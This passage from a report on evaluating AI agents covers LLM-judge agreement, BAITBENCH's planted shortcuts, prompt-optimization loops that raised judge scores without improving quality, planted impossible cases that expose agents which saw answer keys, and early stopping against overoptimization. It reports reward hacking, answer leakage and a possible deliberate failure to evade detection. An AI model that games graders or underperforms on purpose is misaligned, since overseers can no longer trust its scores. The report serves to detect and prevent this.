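Zhou's panel shows that a second model can share most of the first one's blind spots. Agreement between two strong judges can also be misleading. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to judge the runs, and the two agreed 93.6% of the time. People also labelled 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. Of the 23 clear cases where the two judges agreed, they matched the human label in 18. The judges are probably more accurate across all runs, but their agreement rate overstates their accuracy on difficult ones.

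A second judge is more useful if it does a different job from the first. Zhou told a judge to work out each problem again before deciding, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%. This method works because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself. It can't be used on an open problem that the judge can't solve, or on a web page, which has no single right answer.

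Wahi's code-based checks used almost no compute. Running the 100-case suite took about 45 million tokens, compared with 15,000 for the models that diagnosed, wrote and graded the edit. The report lists 13 interventions in about fifty rounds of search. Three stopped edits that told the agent to read files or run commands, and two stopped edits with too many examples. The last two interventions may have been avoidable, because the Optimizer's instructions allowed up to three examples per round while the code allowed only one.

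Six of the 13 were changes that the Teacher had approved but that then lowered the pass rate. One of them cut the number of passes from eight to three on a suite of nine cases. Rerunning the suite caught these changes, but the rerun depends on the same marking as the search, so it would have approved the stock phrasing that raised the reasoning score to 80.0%. The evidence that this phrasing hadn't improved quality came from another measure, the agent's precision at finding faulty clauses, which hadn't changed. Similarly, MADE's average score rose while the number of finished projects fell.

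**Impossible cases.** One case in Wahi's contract suites mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract gives that answer, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer key. Wahi now plants a case like this in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method works even if nobody knows how the answers leaked, but it would miss an agent that failed the planted case on purpose.

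However, an impossible case also has a wrong label. If it is among the failed training cases given to the Critic, the loop may change the prompt to satisfy it, much as it deleted the tax rules. Keeping the planted cases out of the training set avoids this.

**Early stopping.** A team can't use the judge's score to decide when to stop, because the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. PROCTOR halts when the training pass rate stops improving, which saves money on a stalled search but won't stop one that is exploiting the judge. It also warns when the training rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't. Most of its held-out sets have four to eight cases, so one case moves the rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, and the warning can easily be a false alarm.

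Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold scores, which a real search doesn't have. Their rule about the number of comparisons gives a rough idea of how far a search can optimize against a trained preference model, but it doesn't cover a judge that only follows a prompt, which wasn't trained on a known number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty made the true score level off sooner and didn't improve the quality reached at a given divergence, so it was no better than stopping early.

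The stopping point doesn't have to be exact. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 148 answers, but stopping at 10 still gives 83% of the maximum gain, and stopping at 1,000 gives 95%. If the team has saved every version, running the search too long wastes computing time but doesn't lose the best candidate.
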